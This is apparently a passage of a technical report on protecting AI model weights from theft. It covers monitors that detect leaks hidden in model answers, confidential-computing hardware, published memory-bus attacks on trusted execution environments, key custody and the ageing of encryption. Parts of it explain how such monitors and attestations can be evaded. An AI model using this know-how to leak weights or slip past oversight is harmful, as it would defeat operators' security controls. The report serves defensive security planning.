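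The calculation assumes that the checking server hasn't been compromised, nobody can alter the logs, the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and no data leaves by other routes, such as the signals that shielding is meant to stop. Someone skilled enough to take over the machines that run the model may be able to take over the checking server too. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest running it on separate equipment, perhaps with almost no network connection.

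*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a way to combine weak evidence from many answers, which earlier work left open and which matters most against a thief who steals the weights slowly. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λ(A − q) after each answer. Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 10% and λ has its highest permitted value of 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long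 it runs, provided that the prompts, model and software stay like those used to set q. These will change over a decade, so the operator would have to recalibrate the monitor after each change, on servers known to be honest.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It did much worse against thieves who knew the seed and changed only tokens in near-ties. It caught all of them within 250 answers on one model, at 0.026 bits per token, but none on another, at 0.030.

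Even that undetected leak is very slow behind a tight cap. At 1,600 tokens per second, 0.030 bits per token comes to about 48 bits per second, so leaking a compressed copy of the trillion-weight model would take roughly 750 years. Compressing the answers tenfold lets ten times as many tokens through, which cuts the time to about 75 years. The combination could protect weights for decades, though an encryption key would still leak within seconds.

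### Links between sites

Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between a company's sites, with two encryptors from different makers on each link, but no direct network link between weight enclaves. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives.

Whether long-distance links can be trusted at all is still disputed. Someone who taps the line gets only encrypted data and has to defeat two different products to read it. But the most capable states can spend years looking for flaws in both, or record the traffic and wait until they can decrypt it. Connecting enclaves at the speeds that training needs would also defeat the purpose of the outbound cap, because a link that fast could carry the whole model within seconds or minutes. A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, a proposal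 for verifying international AI agreements, similarly calls training across several data centers tricky because the links carry extreme amounts of data and are hard to secure. Reliability is also a problem, since an encryptor that cuts the link when it fails keeps the data safe but stops the work. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide backups.

Drives are easier to count and guard than a cable hundreds of kilometers long. But a single drive can hold the whole model, so the model's safety depends on the encryption key and the people who carry the drive.

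The ban on fast links mainly affects training. Sites that train a model together regularly exchange gradients, the corrections each site calculates for the weights. For a trillion weights at 8 bits per correction, one exchange is 8 trillion bits. An exchange every ten seconds would need 800 gigabits per second. Under the 25-kilobit cap, a single exchange would take ten years. A daily courier would allow one exchange a day instead of 8,640. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, might work with daily exchanges, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. The rule has little effect on a facility that only runs finished models, since each site needs just one delivery of drives for every new model.

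## Servers and accelerators that keep weights from their own operators

The drives that deliver a new model hold encrypted weights, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). On an ordinary server, anyone with full administrative control can copy the decrypted weights. Confidential computing tries to confine them to trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that even an administrator can't read.

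### From the drive to the chip

An AI server has an ordinary processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and reads the drives, and several AI chips, called accelerators or GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic. Engineers call the CPU and its software the host. In Nvidia's current design, both the CPU and the GPU have a trusted execution environment (TEE). Loading and running a model in this design takes six steps. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype of the CPU's part that uses an encrypted model and sample health data.

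1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, a TEE big enough for an operating system and its programs, and computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The CPU and the GPU each sign an attestation that reports what they are and what they are running. The signing keys trace back to the manufacturer.
3. A separate key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it releases the decryption key to the TEE.
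4. The TEE reads the encrypted weights from the drive and decrypts them.
5. It encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU and sends them over. The GPU decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory for as long as the model is in service.
6. Prompts take the same route. The GPU computes the answer and encrypts it before sending it back.

| Where the weights are | Their form | What administrators and host software can read | What a technician with a probe can read |
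|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Encrypted | Encrypted data | Encrypted data |
| Inside the CPU | Plain | Nothing, if the TEE holds | Nothing without opening the chip |
| The CPU's memory modules | Encrypted | At most encrypted data | Encrypted data, with patterns that can give away secrets |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted data | Encrypted data |
| The GPU's memory | Plain | Nothing, if the access rules hold | The weights, if the probe can reach them |
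| The GPU's computing cores | Plain | Nothing, if the TEE holds | Possibly fragments, from an opened chip |

An administrator can still see file sizes, the timing of requests and the power the machine draws, and can copy the encrypted files or switch the server off. Whoever controls the key server can do far more, because adding one malicious program to the approved list gives that program the weights. Confidential computing therefore moves trust from the people who run the servers to the people who approve the software. RAND's conditions for TEEs at SL4 and SL5 partly address this risk. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them, the TEE must withstand physical attacks, the key must originate and stay inside it, and the code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

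Weights in GPU memory are unencrypted, so only access rules protect them. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the chip reads the weights repeatedly as it produces an answer, and encrypting them there would slow every read too much. A probe on that memory would capture the weights in plain form. GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip, with no slot for a probe, so attaching one probably takes a laboratory and could easily destroy the chip.

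Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the order of the weights in GPU memory, so that a raw copy no longer shows where each layer begins. They aim only to make theft harder. A state agency with all the weights and a few years to sort them could probably reconstruct the model.

Jain and colleagues say that most AI services don't use confidential computing, so the link to the GPU carries unencrypted data. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers rebuilt a neural network without loss from that traffic alone.

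### The management controller

Almost every server contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and software, usually has its own network port, and keeps running when the server is switched off. Staff use it to restart a crashed machine, install an operating system remotely, or replace the motherboard firmware, the software that starts before the operating system. An attacker who takes over the controller can do much of what a person standing at the server could, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the attacker.

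TEEs are designed to withstand this. Their designers assume that the motherboard firmware and the host's operating system are hostile, and a controller that reads the CPU's memory gets only encrypted data. But the controller can still load malicious firmware, which at least one attack described below requires. An attacker can also use it to read the server's temperature and power use without eavesdropping equipment, and someone who takes over all the controllers in a hall can switch off the whole hall.

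Isolating the management network, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommends, helps against outsiders but does little to stop an attacker who already controls a machine on it. An operator could disconnect the management controllers, but someone would then have to walk to a server each time it crashed, so more people would be near the hardware more often. For a facility that rarely changes its software, disabling remote firmware updates while keeping remote restarts looks like the better compromise.

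### What current products protect, and the cost

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines on the CPU, and Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. Nvidia extended the idea to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which encrypts the link to the CPU. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the fast links between GPUs, which matter because a large model is spread over many chips. The next generation, Rubin, encrypts every connection within a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia said in March 2026 that Rubin chips were in full production and due to ship in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

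*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running with and without confidential computing on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs. With the protection on, well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput and training lost 10% to 13%. Unmodified software could lose 30% to 40%.

The arithmetic itself runs at full speed. The losses come from communication:

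- **Instructions from the host.** Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 180 instructions per step, protection made the work 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the instructions into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%.
- **Traffic between GPUs.** Encryption takes 10% to 18% of the bandwidth, and bundling doesn't help. Training suffers most because its GPUs exchange data constantly.
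- **Loading.** Filling one GPU's 183 gigabytes takes about 52 seconds instead of 4, but this happens only when a model starts.

For the 100-megawatt site with $3.2 billion of hardware, a loss of 1% to 3% is equivalent to losing $32 million to $96 million of hardware, and a loss of 10% to 13% is equivalent to losing $320 million to $416 million. Jain and colleagues cite older estimates of 10% to 20% extra delay as a reason companies skip the protection. The newer figures come from Confidential.ai, a company in the field, but Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia reports similar ones. A loss of a few percent is no longer a good reason to run inference on a valuable model without the protection.

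Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works, but on Blackwell it has a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's design, reports that the confidential virtual machine on the CPU has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine doesn't need to defeat any of the GPU's own defenses. Rubin's extra encryption doesn't by itself remove the GPU's dependence on the CPU.

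### Attacks on the CPU's protection

Breaking the CPU's TEE has become cheap for anyone with physical access to the server. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small board between the CPU and a memory module to record or alter what passes between them. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, says the attack's hardware costs less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts worth $159.

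| Attack | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory that Intel's SGX protects |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Secrets that SGX protects, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Control of Intel confidential virtual machines and forged attestations; a smaller effect on AMD |

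*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to how the CPU encrypts its memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can recognize values that recur. DDRop instead exploits the CPU's inability to tell whether the data it reads back is current. Intel's older chips for personal computers had stronger protection, but only for up to 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped that protection on servers to cover a terabyte, and a large model needs that much memory.

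Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel declined to list Battering RAM and WireTap in the public register of vulnerabilities, though it recommended a stronger memory mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It kept its position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its three latest server processor generations as affected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, SC Media reported in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that even Intel's stronger mode did not prevent forged attestations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a real fix requires new ones.

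The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers trust its guards, and *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about guarded data centers. The position fits a high-security AI facility badly, because the technician who replaces faulty memory modules there is one of the insiders the TEE should keep out. The DDRop board takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The board runs at the memory's normal speed and is harder to notice than TEE.fail's equipment, which was bulkier and slowed the memory. An attacker could also plant a board before delivery.

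None of the four teams stole a large model, but forged attestations would let a thief do so without accessing GPU memory. A thief with an attestation key from any genuine Intel processor, including one in their own server, can get a key server to accept an unprotected machine as trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues got unprotected workloads past Nvidia's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer. The researchers told SecurityWeek that trust in the GPU depends on a TEE on the CPU.

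A fairly simple defense against forgeries from outside is for the key server to accept only processors on a list of the facility's own machines. Chuang and colleagues describe this approach, and some blockchain services are adopting it. Keeping such a list is much easier for a closed facility than for a public cloud, because a closed facility knows every server it owns. With the list in place, a thief has to attack a listed machine, which usually means getting into the building.

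Attestation shows what software is running but does not reliably show which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and that none stopped an attacker from passing on a genuine server's attestation while diverting the connection to a compromised server. On a closed network, the attacker would first need to control a machine inside it.

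Attacks that use only software are more worrying for the long term, because guards can't stop them. Researchers published at least three against AMD in the first five months of 2026:

- StackWarp let someone with control of the host run code inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had sent out the main updates in July and October 2025, before the attack became public, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
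- Fabricked used malicious motherboard firmware to read and alter protected memory and forge attestations, and it worked every time. AMD had known since August 2025 and released updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan server chips. An update can't take back a secret that has already left a chip, so an operator has to drop that chip from the list.

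These attacks require control of the host, which an outsider would have to gain first. But Fabricked was published eight months after it was reported, and an attacker years ahead of public knowledge probably knows of similar unreported flaws. An operator planning for a decade should expect the CPU's TEE to fail several times and make sure the outbound cap still holds each time.

### What SL5 would still need

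*Isolation that the accelerator controls.* Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU itself to block the host's access to GPU memory before decrypting anything, and to restore access only after encrypting the results. The key server would give the key directly to the accelerator, and the CPU would only pass on encrypted data, so the 2025 memory attacks would record nothing useful. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, leaves the CPU out of the trusted part in this way.

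This looks like the most achievable of the missing features, because it mainly rearranges functions that chips already have. But only the chipmaker can add it, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their 2028 or 2029 goal. A customer who wants it in a chip due in 2028 would probably have to be negotiating already.

A hostile host can combine approved programs in harmful ways, so checking that every program on the GPU carries a valid signature is not enough. For example, a layer of a model multiplies a table of weights by a list of input numbers. If the input is a one followed by zeros, the result is the first column of the table. A host that could choose the inputs and read the results could copy the whole table column by column by moving the one along the list, using only approved multiplications.

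Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware can check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, or programmers can fuse many operations into one large program that never releases intermediate results. The second doesn't need the chipmaker's help but takes a lot of programming. In one standard serving program that Asad and Grunseid measured, the host still sent about 185 separate submissions per step. Using fewer, larger programs would also reduce encryption overhead.

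For a facility that only runs finished models, either remedy seems feasible within a few years, because the model repeats nearly the same sequence for every token. Research is much harder to protect this way, because staff who study how a model works need to read its internal values and constantly change their programs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the remedies would work for training and research.

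*Tamper sensing around the computing cores.* Hardware security modules store keys and erase them when someone tries to open the case. Thiergart and colleagues want similar protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, possibly including automatic erasure of that data (zeroization). A Blackwell GPU's memory moves about 8 terabytes per second, so overwriting 183 gigabytes would take roughly a fortieth of a second, if the chip still has power and executes the command.

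Heat and false alarms are harder problems. A GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests drew more than 700 watts, and anything wrapped tightly around the chip to detect drilling also hinders cooling. The 100-megawatt site has 800 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 57,600 GPUs. If each GPU's sensor gave one false alarm every ten years, the site would have about 16 a day. The weights reload within minutes, but reloading them automatically would reward an attacker who had set off the alarm on purpose, so someone would have to inspect the hardware each time.

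Sensors on a whole rack are probably more realistic in the near term than sensors on every chip. This design would need 800 enclosures instead of 57,600, and the enclosures would also protect the CPU's memory modules and could provide the radio shielding. The server would need to erase its weights before any planned repair. The design would be weaker than chip-level sensors against someone who gets a thin probe past the rack's sensors.

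In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" as the eighth. The module would be specialized hardware that guards weights against theft or misuse.

How feasible a sealed module is depends on what it contains. One that only stores the weights and sends them to approved GPUs would be fairly easy to build. It could limit how often anyone loads the model, but it would add little protection beyond an encrypted drive and a good key server, because the weights would still be unencrypted in the GPUs. A module that never lets the weights out must also do the computing. For Kimi K3, which has a recommended minimum of 64 chips, that means sealing roughly a full rack, including its power and cooling. Such a module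 would first need accelerator-controlled isolation, approved sequences of operations and working tamper sensors, so it is the least likely of the four to be ready by 2029. Its owner would also have to replace the whole module, or break the seal, whenever enough of its chips had failed.

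## Keys, stored copies and encryption over decades

Encrypting a model reduces what the operator has to keep secret from terabytes to a 256-bit key. That key fits on a slip of paper and is small enough to get past a cap on outbound data, so the operator has to guard it against theft and loss for as long as the weights matter.

### The data key and the master key

Operators commonly encrypt stored data with two layers of keys. For model weights, the process works like this:

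1. Software generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it. It uses AES, the standard symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts.
2. The software passes the data key to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key. The HSM encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under the master key and returns about 40 bytes.
3. The software stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights and erases the unwrapped one.
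4. When a server needs the model, the key server sends the wrapped key back to the HSM, which unwraps it if the request meets the operator's rules.

The master key never leaves the HSM unencrypted. Replacing it is quick, because the HSM only has to rewrap the data key, which takes up 40 bytes when wrapped, and nobody has to re-encrypt 1.56 terabytes. But a new master key doesn't help if someone has already copied the data key, so it makes sense to give each stored copy of the model its own data key.

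GCM, the usual form of AES for this purpose, also attaches a tag that reveals any alteration to the data. The tag doesn't reveal that someone has swapped a file for an older, valid version, so the operator has to record separately which version is current. GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so Kimi K3 would have to be split into at least 23 pieces.

An HSM prevents people from copying the master key but not from misusing it. An attacker who takes over the key server can use the HSM to unwrap the data keys. Requiring two people to approve every request would prevent this for an archive that staff open once a year, but it would be impractical for a hall of 800 racks, where at least one server probably has to reload its weights every day.

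FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices, defines four levels of protection:

| Level | Physical protection | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role, such as "administrator" |
| 3 | A strong case; opening a cover erases the keys | By individual |
| 4 | Sensors on all sides that trigger erasure; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual, with more than one proof of identity |

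Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the encryptors on links between sites. Level 4 seems better for the HSM that holds the master key, because a thief who steals it has unlimited time to attack it. A certificate at any level covers only the device, not the operator's rules about who may ask it to unwrap keys.

### Splitting the master key

HSMs break, so the operator needs a backup of the master key. Anyone who holds the whole backup can decrypt every model, and if only one person holds it, every model could become unreadable if that person has an accident. Threshold key sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, addresses both problems by dividing the key among several custodians so that any large enough group of them can rebuild it.

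For example, suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that numbers start again from 0 after 10. The operator picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates the line 7 + 4x at x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 11, 15 and 19, which become 0, 4 and 8 modulo 11. The operator gives one of these values to each of three custodians.

Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. Custodians 1 and 2 see that the line rises by 4 at each step, so they subtract 4 from custodian 1's share of 0 and get −4, which is 7 modulo 11. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through that share's point. Real systems use numbers of 256 bits or more, and they replace the line with a curve if recovery requires more than two shares.

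A thief could steal one share now and another in five years. The custodians can stop the thief from recovering the secret with those two shares by adding a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x, to the original line. The new line is 7 + 9x, its shares are 5, 3 and 1, and the secret is still 7. A thief who combines custodian 1's old share, 0, with custodian 2's new share, 3, gets 8 instead of 7. The custodians have to destroy the old shares, because any two of them still give 7.

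Requiring more shares to recover a key makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose that, over ten years, each of five custodians has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
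| 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

Three out of five is a sensible choice on these invented figures. Refreshing the shares every year would further lower the risk of theft, because a thief would need three shares from the same year. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a state agency that has identified one custodian will probably look for the others.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) suggests requiring three of five holders to cooperate to use an internet key, with the holders in different countries so that no single government can compel three of them. An AI company could do the same if it worries about its own government, but a foreign agency could approach any holder abroad.

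### Key ceremonies

Splitting a key into shares doesn't protect it if someone copied the key before the split. A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which several people create, use or restore an important key in front of witnesses, so that no participant can copy it.

The best public record of long-term key protection comes from the root key of the internet's naming system. When computers look up an address, they detect forged answers by checking signatures that trace back to this key. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, has held key ceremonies about four times a year since 2010, at two sites in Virginia and California. It publishes the scripts and streams the ceremonies.

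At a typical ceremony, staff take the HSM and a set of smart cards out of separate safes. The HSM works only if at least three of the site's seven outside volunteers take part. An administrator follows the script and uses an offline laptop to sign the keys that the naming system will use over the next three months. Everything then goes back into numbered tamper-evident bags. Seven other people hold shares of what is needed to rebuild the key after a disaster, and five of them have to cooperate to do so.

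No theft of the root key is publicly known, but ICANN has had several problems with access and timing. In February 2020 a safe's lock failed, which delayed the ceremony a few days until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept most volunteers at home, so ICANN had them send in their safe deposit box keys and signed nine months' worth of material at once. ICANN also postponed the first replacement of the root key by a year, to October 2018, because many networks weren't ready.

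An AI operator could copy most of this for its master key, including preparing far enough ahead that a missed meeting does no harm. It probably can't copy the openness, because ICANN publishes its volunteers' names and a spy agency would find a similar list of the operator's custodians very useful. The public couldn't observe a private ceremony, so the operator would need outside auditors whom it trusts with the custodians' identities.

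### How the two kinds of encryption age

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, so two strangers can agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Someone who can solve a certain mathematical problem can calculate the private key from the public one. For RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the problem is finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem and shorter keys.

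According to AI Frontiers, new mathematics threatens public-key methods more than symmetric ones. Symmetric methods can scramble data thoroughly in many ways, and it would be surprising if a single trick undid them all. Only a few highly structured operations are suitable for public-key encryption, and mathematicians have already broken some of them. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum cryptography (public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers), in an hour on an ordinary PC.

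256-bit symmetric keys have lost very little of their strength over time. A trillion machines that each tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10⁴⁵ years on average to find one. The best general quantum method reduces the work to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take a machine doing a billion steps per second about 10²² years.

AI systems have also started looking for faster ways to break encryption. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened form of AES in July 2026. The weakened cipher has a 128-bit key and only 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attacker must choose 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of data and obtain their ciphertext. An encrypted copy of Kimi K3 has only about 2³⁶·⁵ blocks, none of them chosen by the thief, and AES with a 256-bit key uses 14 rounds.

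Stored weights don't need public-key encryption. The data key and the master key can both be symmetric, and couriers can carry keys or key shares between sites. Public-key methods are usually used when a key has to travel over a network, or when one machine has to check another's signature.

### What AI systems found in 2026

*Factoring records.* On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit public challenge number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until earlier that month. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large GPU fleets. RSA keys in normal use have at least 2,048 bits and are still far beyond the reach of this method.

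On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, both use lattices with a repeating structure that makes them efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's new quantum method exploits this structure, which the best practical attacks don't use.

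The improvement appears only at enormous sizes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k is fixed, the running time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed. But the standards fix n at 256 and increase k for more security. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks that are already impractical.

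CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends using the strongest versions of the standards and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the special structure. Encryption based on those lattices is less efficient, but that would hardly matter to a facility that sends a few keys a day.

*Weaknesses in deployed cryptography.* On December 2 the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and suggests 3,072-bit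 RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company's researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had expected to take several more years to migrate their own systems, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. They are withholding their methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

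None of these bodies has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the unofficial claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred something similar from the NSA's guidance. The claims are plausible but unconfirmed, and cryptographers also call a method broken when an attack merely takes less work than it should.

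Official timetables are changing quickly. In late October NIST set 2035 as the last year it would allow quantum-vulnerable public-key methods, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reported that by December 3 NIST was promising a faster schedule, but without dates.

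Weights encrypted with AES-256 look safe from every attack disclosed so far. Signatures are a more serious concern, because chips use them for attestation and to check their own firmware. Intel's attestations, for example, rely on P-256 signatures. If someone could forge them, a key server might release the weights to an impostor.

A forged signature is only useful while someone still trusts the old method, so replacing that method in time solves the problem. However, Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes an NSA warning that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's life. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. An AI company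 doesn't have to follow that rule, but it would be unwise to buy servers in 2027 that can't use those algorithms.

### Ciphertext that a thief already has

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging this risk. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to switch to better encryption, and z the years until someone can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, an attacker will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

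Suppose today's encryption will be broken in ten years and migrating to a replacement takes five. Data that must stay secret for two years is safe, because 2 + 5 is less than 10. A medical conversation that must stay secret for 30 years would be at risk even if migration took only six months, because 30.5 is more than 10. Faster migration still helps, because a thief could then record only six months of traffic that will later become readable, instead of five years.

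Migrating to new encryption doesn't protect data that a thief has already copied, because the thief's copy still has the old encryption. That data is safe only if it no longer needs to be secret by the time the old encryption is broken. An operator can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, but can't do that with a diagnosis or with the weights of a model still in use.

The value of z also depends on the attacker. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found have always existed, so a state agency could have found them earlier. As Soghoian notes, only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA did. For an OC5 attacker, who is by definition years ahead of public knowledge, z may already be zero for some methods.

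Inference data is more exposed than model weights under Mosca's rule. Prompts and answers constantly cross public networks, usually encrypted with keys agreed through public-key methods, and some stay sensitive for decades. Under the SL5 draft, whole models are moved on encrypted drives, so someone tapping a network line can't record them.

Careless delivery of the key can undo that advantage. Suppose a courier carries a drive encrypted with AES-256, and the operator sends the drive's data key over the network, encrypted with RSA. An agency that secretly copied the drive at a border and recorded the network message could read the weights once it could break RSA, without having to break AES.

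Custodians can carry the key by hand to avoid this. The operator can also derive the data key from two secrets, one sent under ML-KEM and one delivered by courier, so that a thief needs both. The operator should be able to change its choice later. NIST has found that replacing cryptographic algorithms has historically taken 10 to 20 years, according to AI Frontiers. A single closed facility should be able to do it much faster, provided its HSMs and encryptors accept new algorithms.

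### Archives of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping that commitment requires the files to stay readable, as well as secret, for decades.

No common storage medium is ideal for storing data for decades. An industry standard for solid-state drives requires a worn data-center drive to hold its data for only three months without power at 40 °C. Magnetic tape lasts much longer, about 30 years in good storage according to manufacturers, but the drives that read it become obsolete sooner. LTO-10 drives, introduced in 2025, can't read tapes from any earlier LTO generation. An archive therefore has to copy its tapes to new ones every decade or so, or maintain a stock of old drives.

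Files can also decay without anyone noticing. Makers of data-center hard disks typically specify up to one unreadable bit per 10¹⁵ bits read. Kimi K3 has about 1.25 × 10¹³ bits, so at that rate, reading it once would carry roughly a 1% chance of an error. Over 20 yearly checks, the chance of at least one error is about 22%. With GCM, a single wrong bit makes the tag check fail for the whole piece, so an archive should use pieces much smaller than 69 gigabytes and keep at least two copies in different places.

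Staff can check a stored copy for decay by recomputing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with a record stored elsewhere. This means reading the whole file, which takes about an hour for Kimi K3 on a current tape. If staff hash the encrypted file, they don't need the key to check it. Extra encrypted copies then add little risk of theft, as long as nobody stores the key with them.

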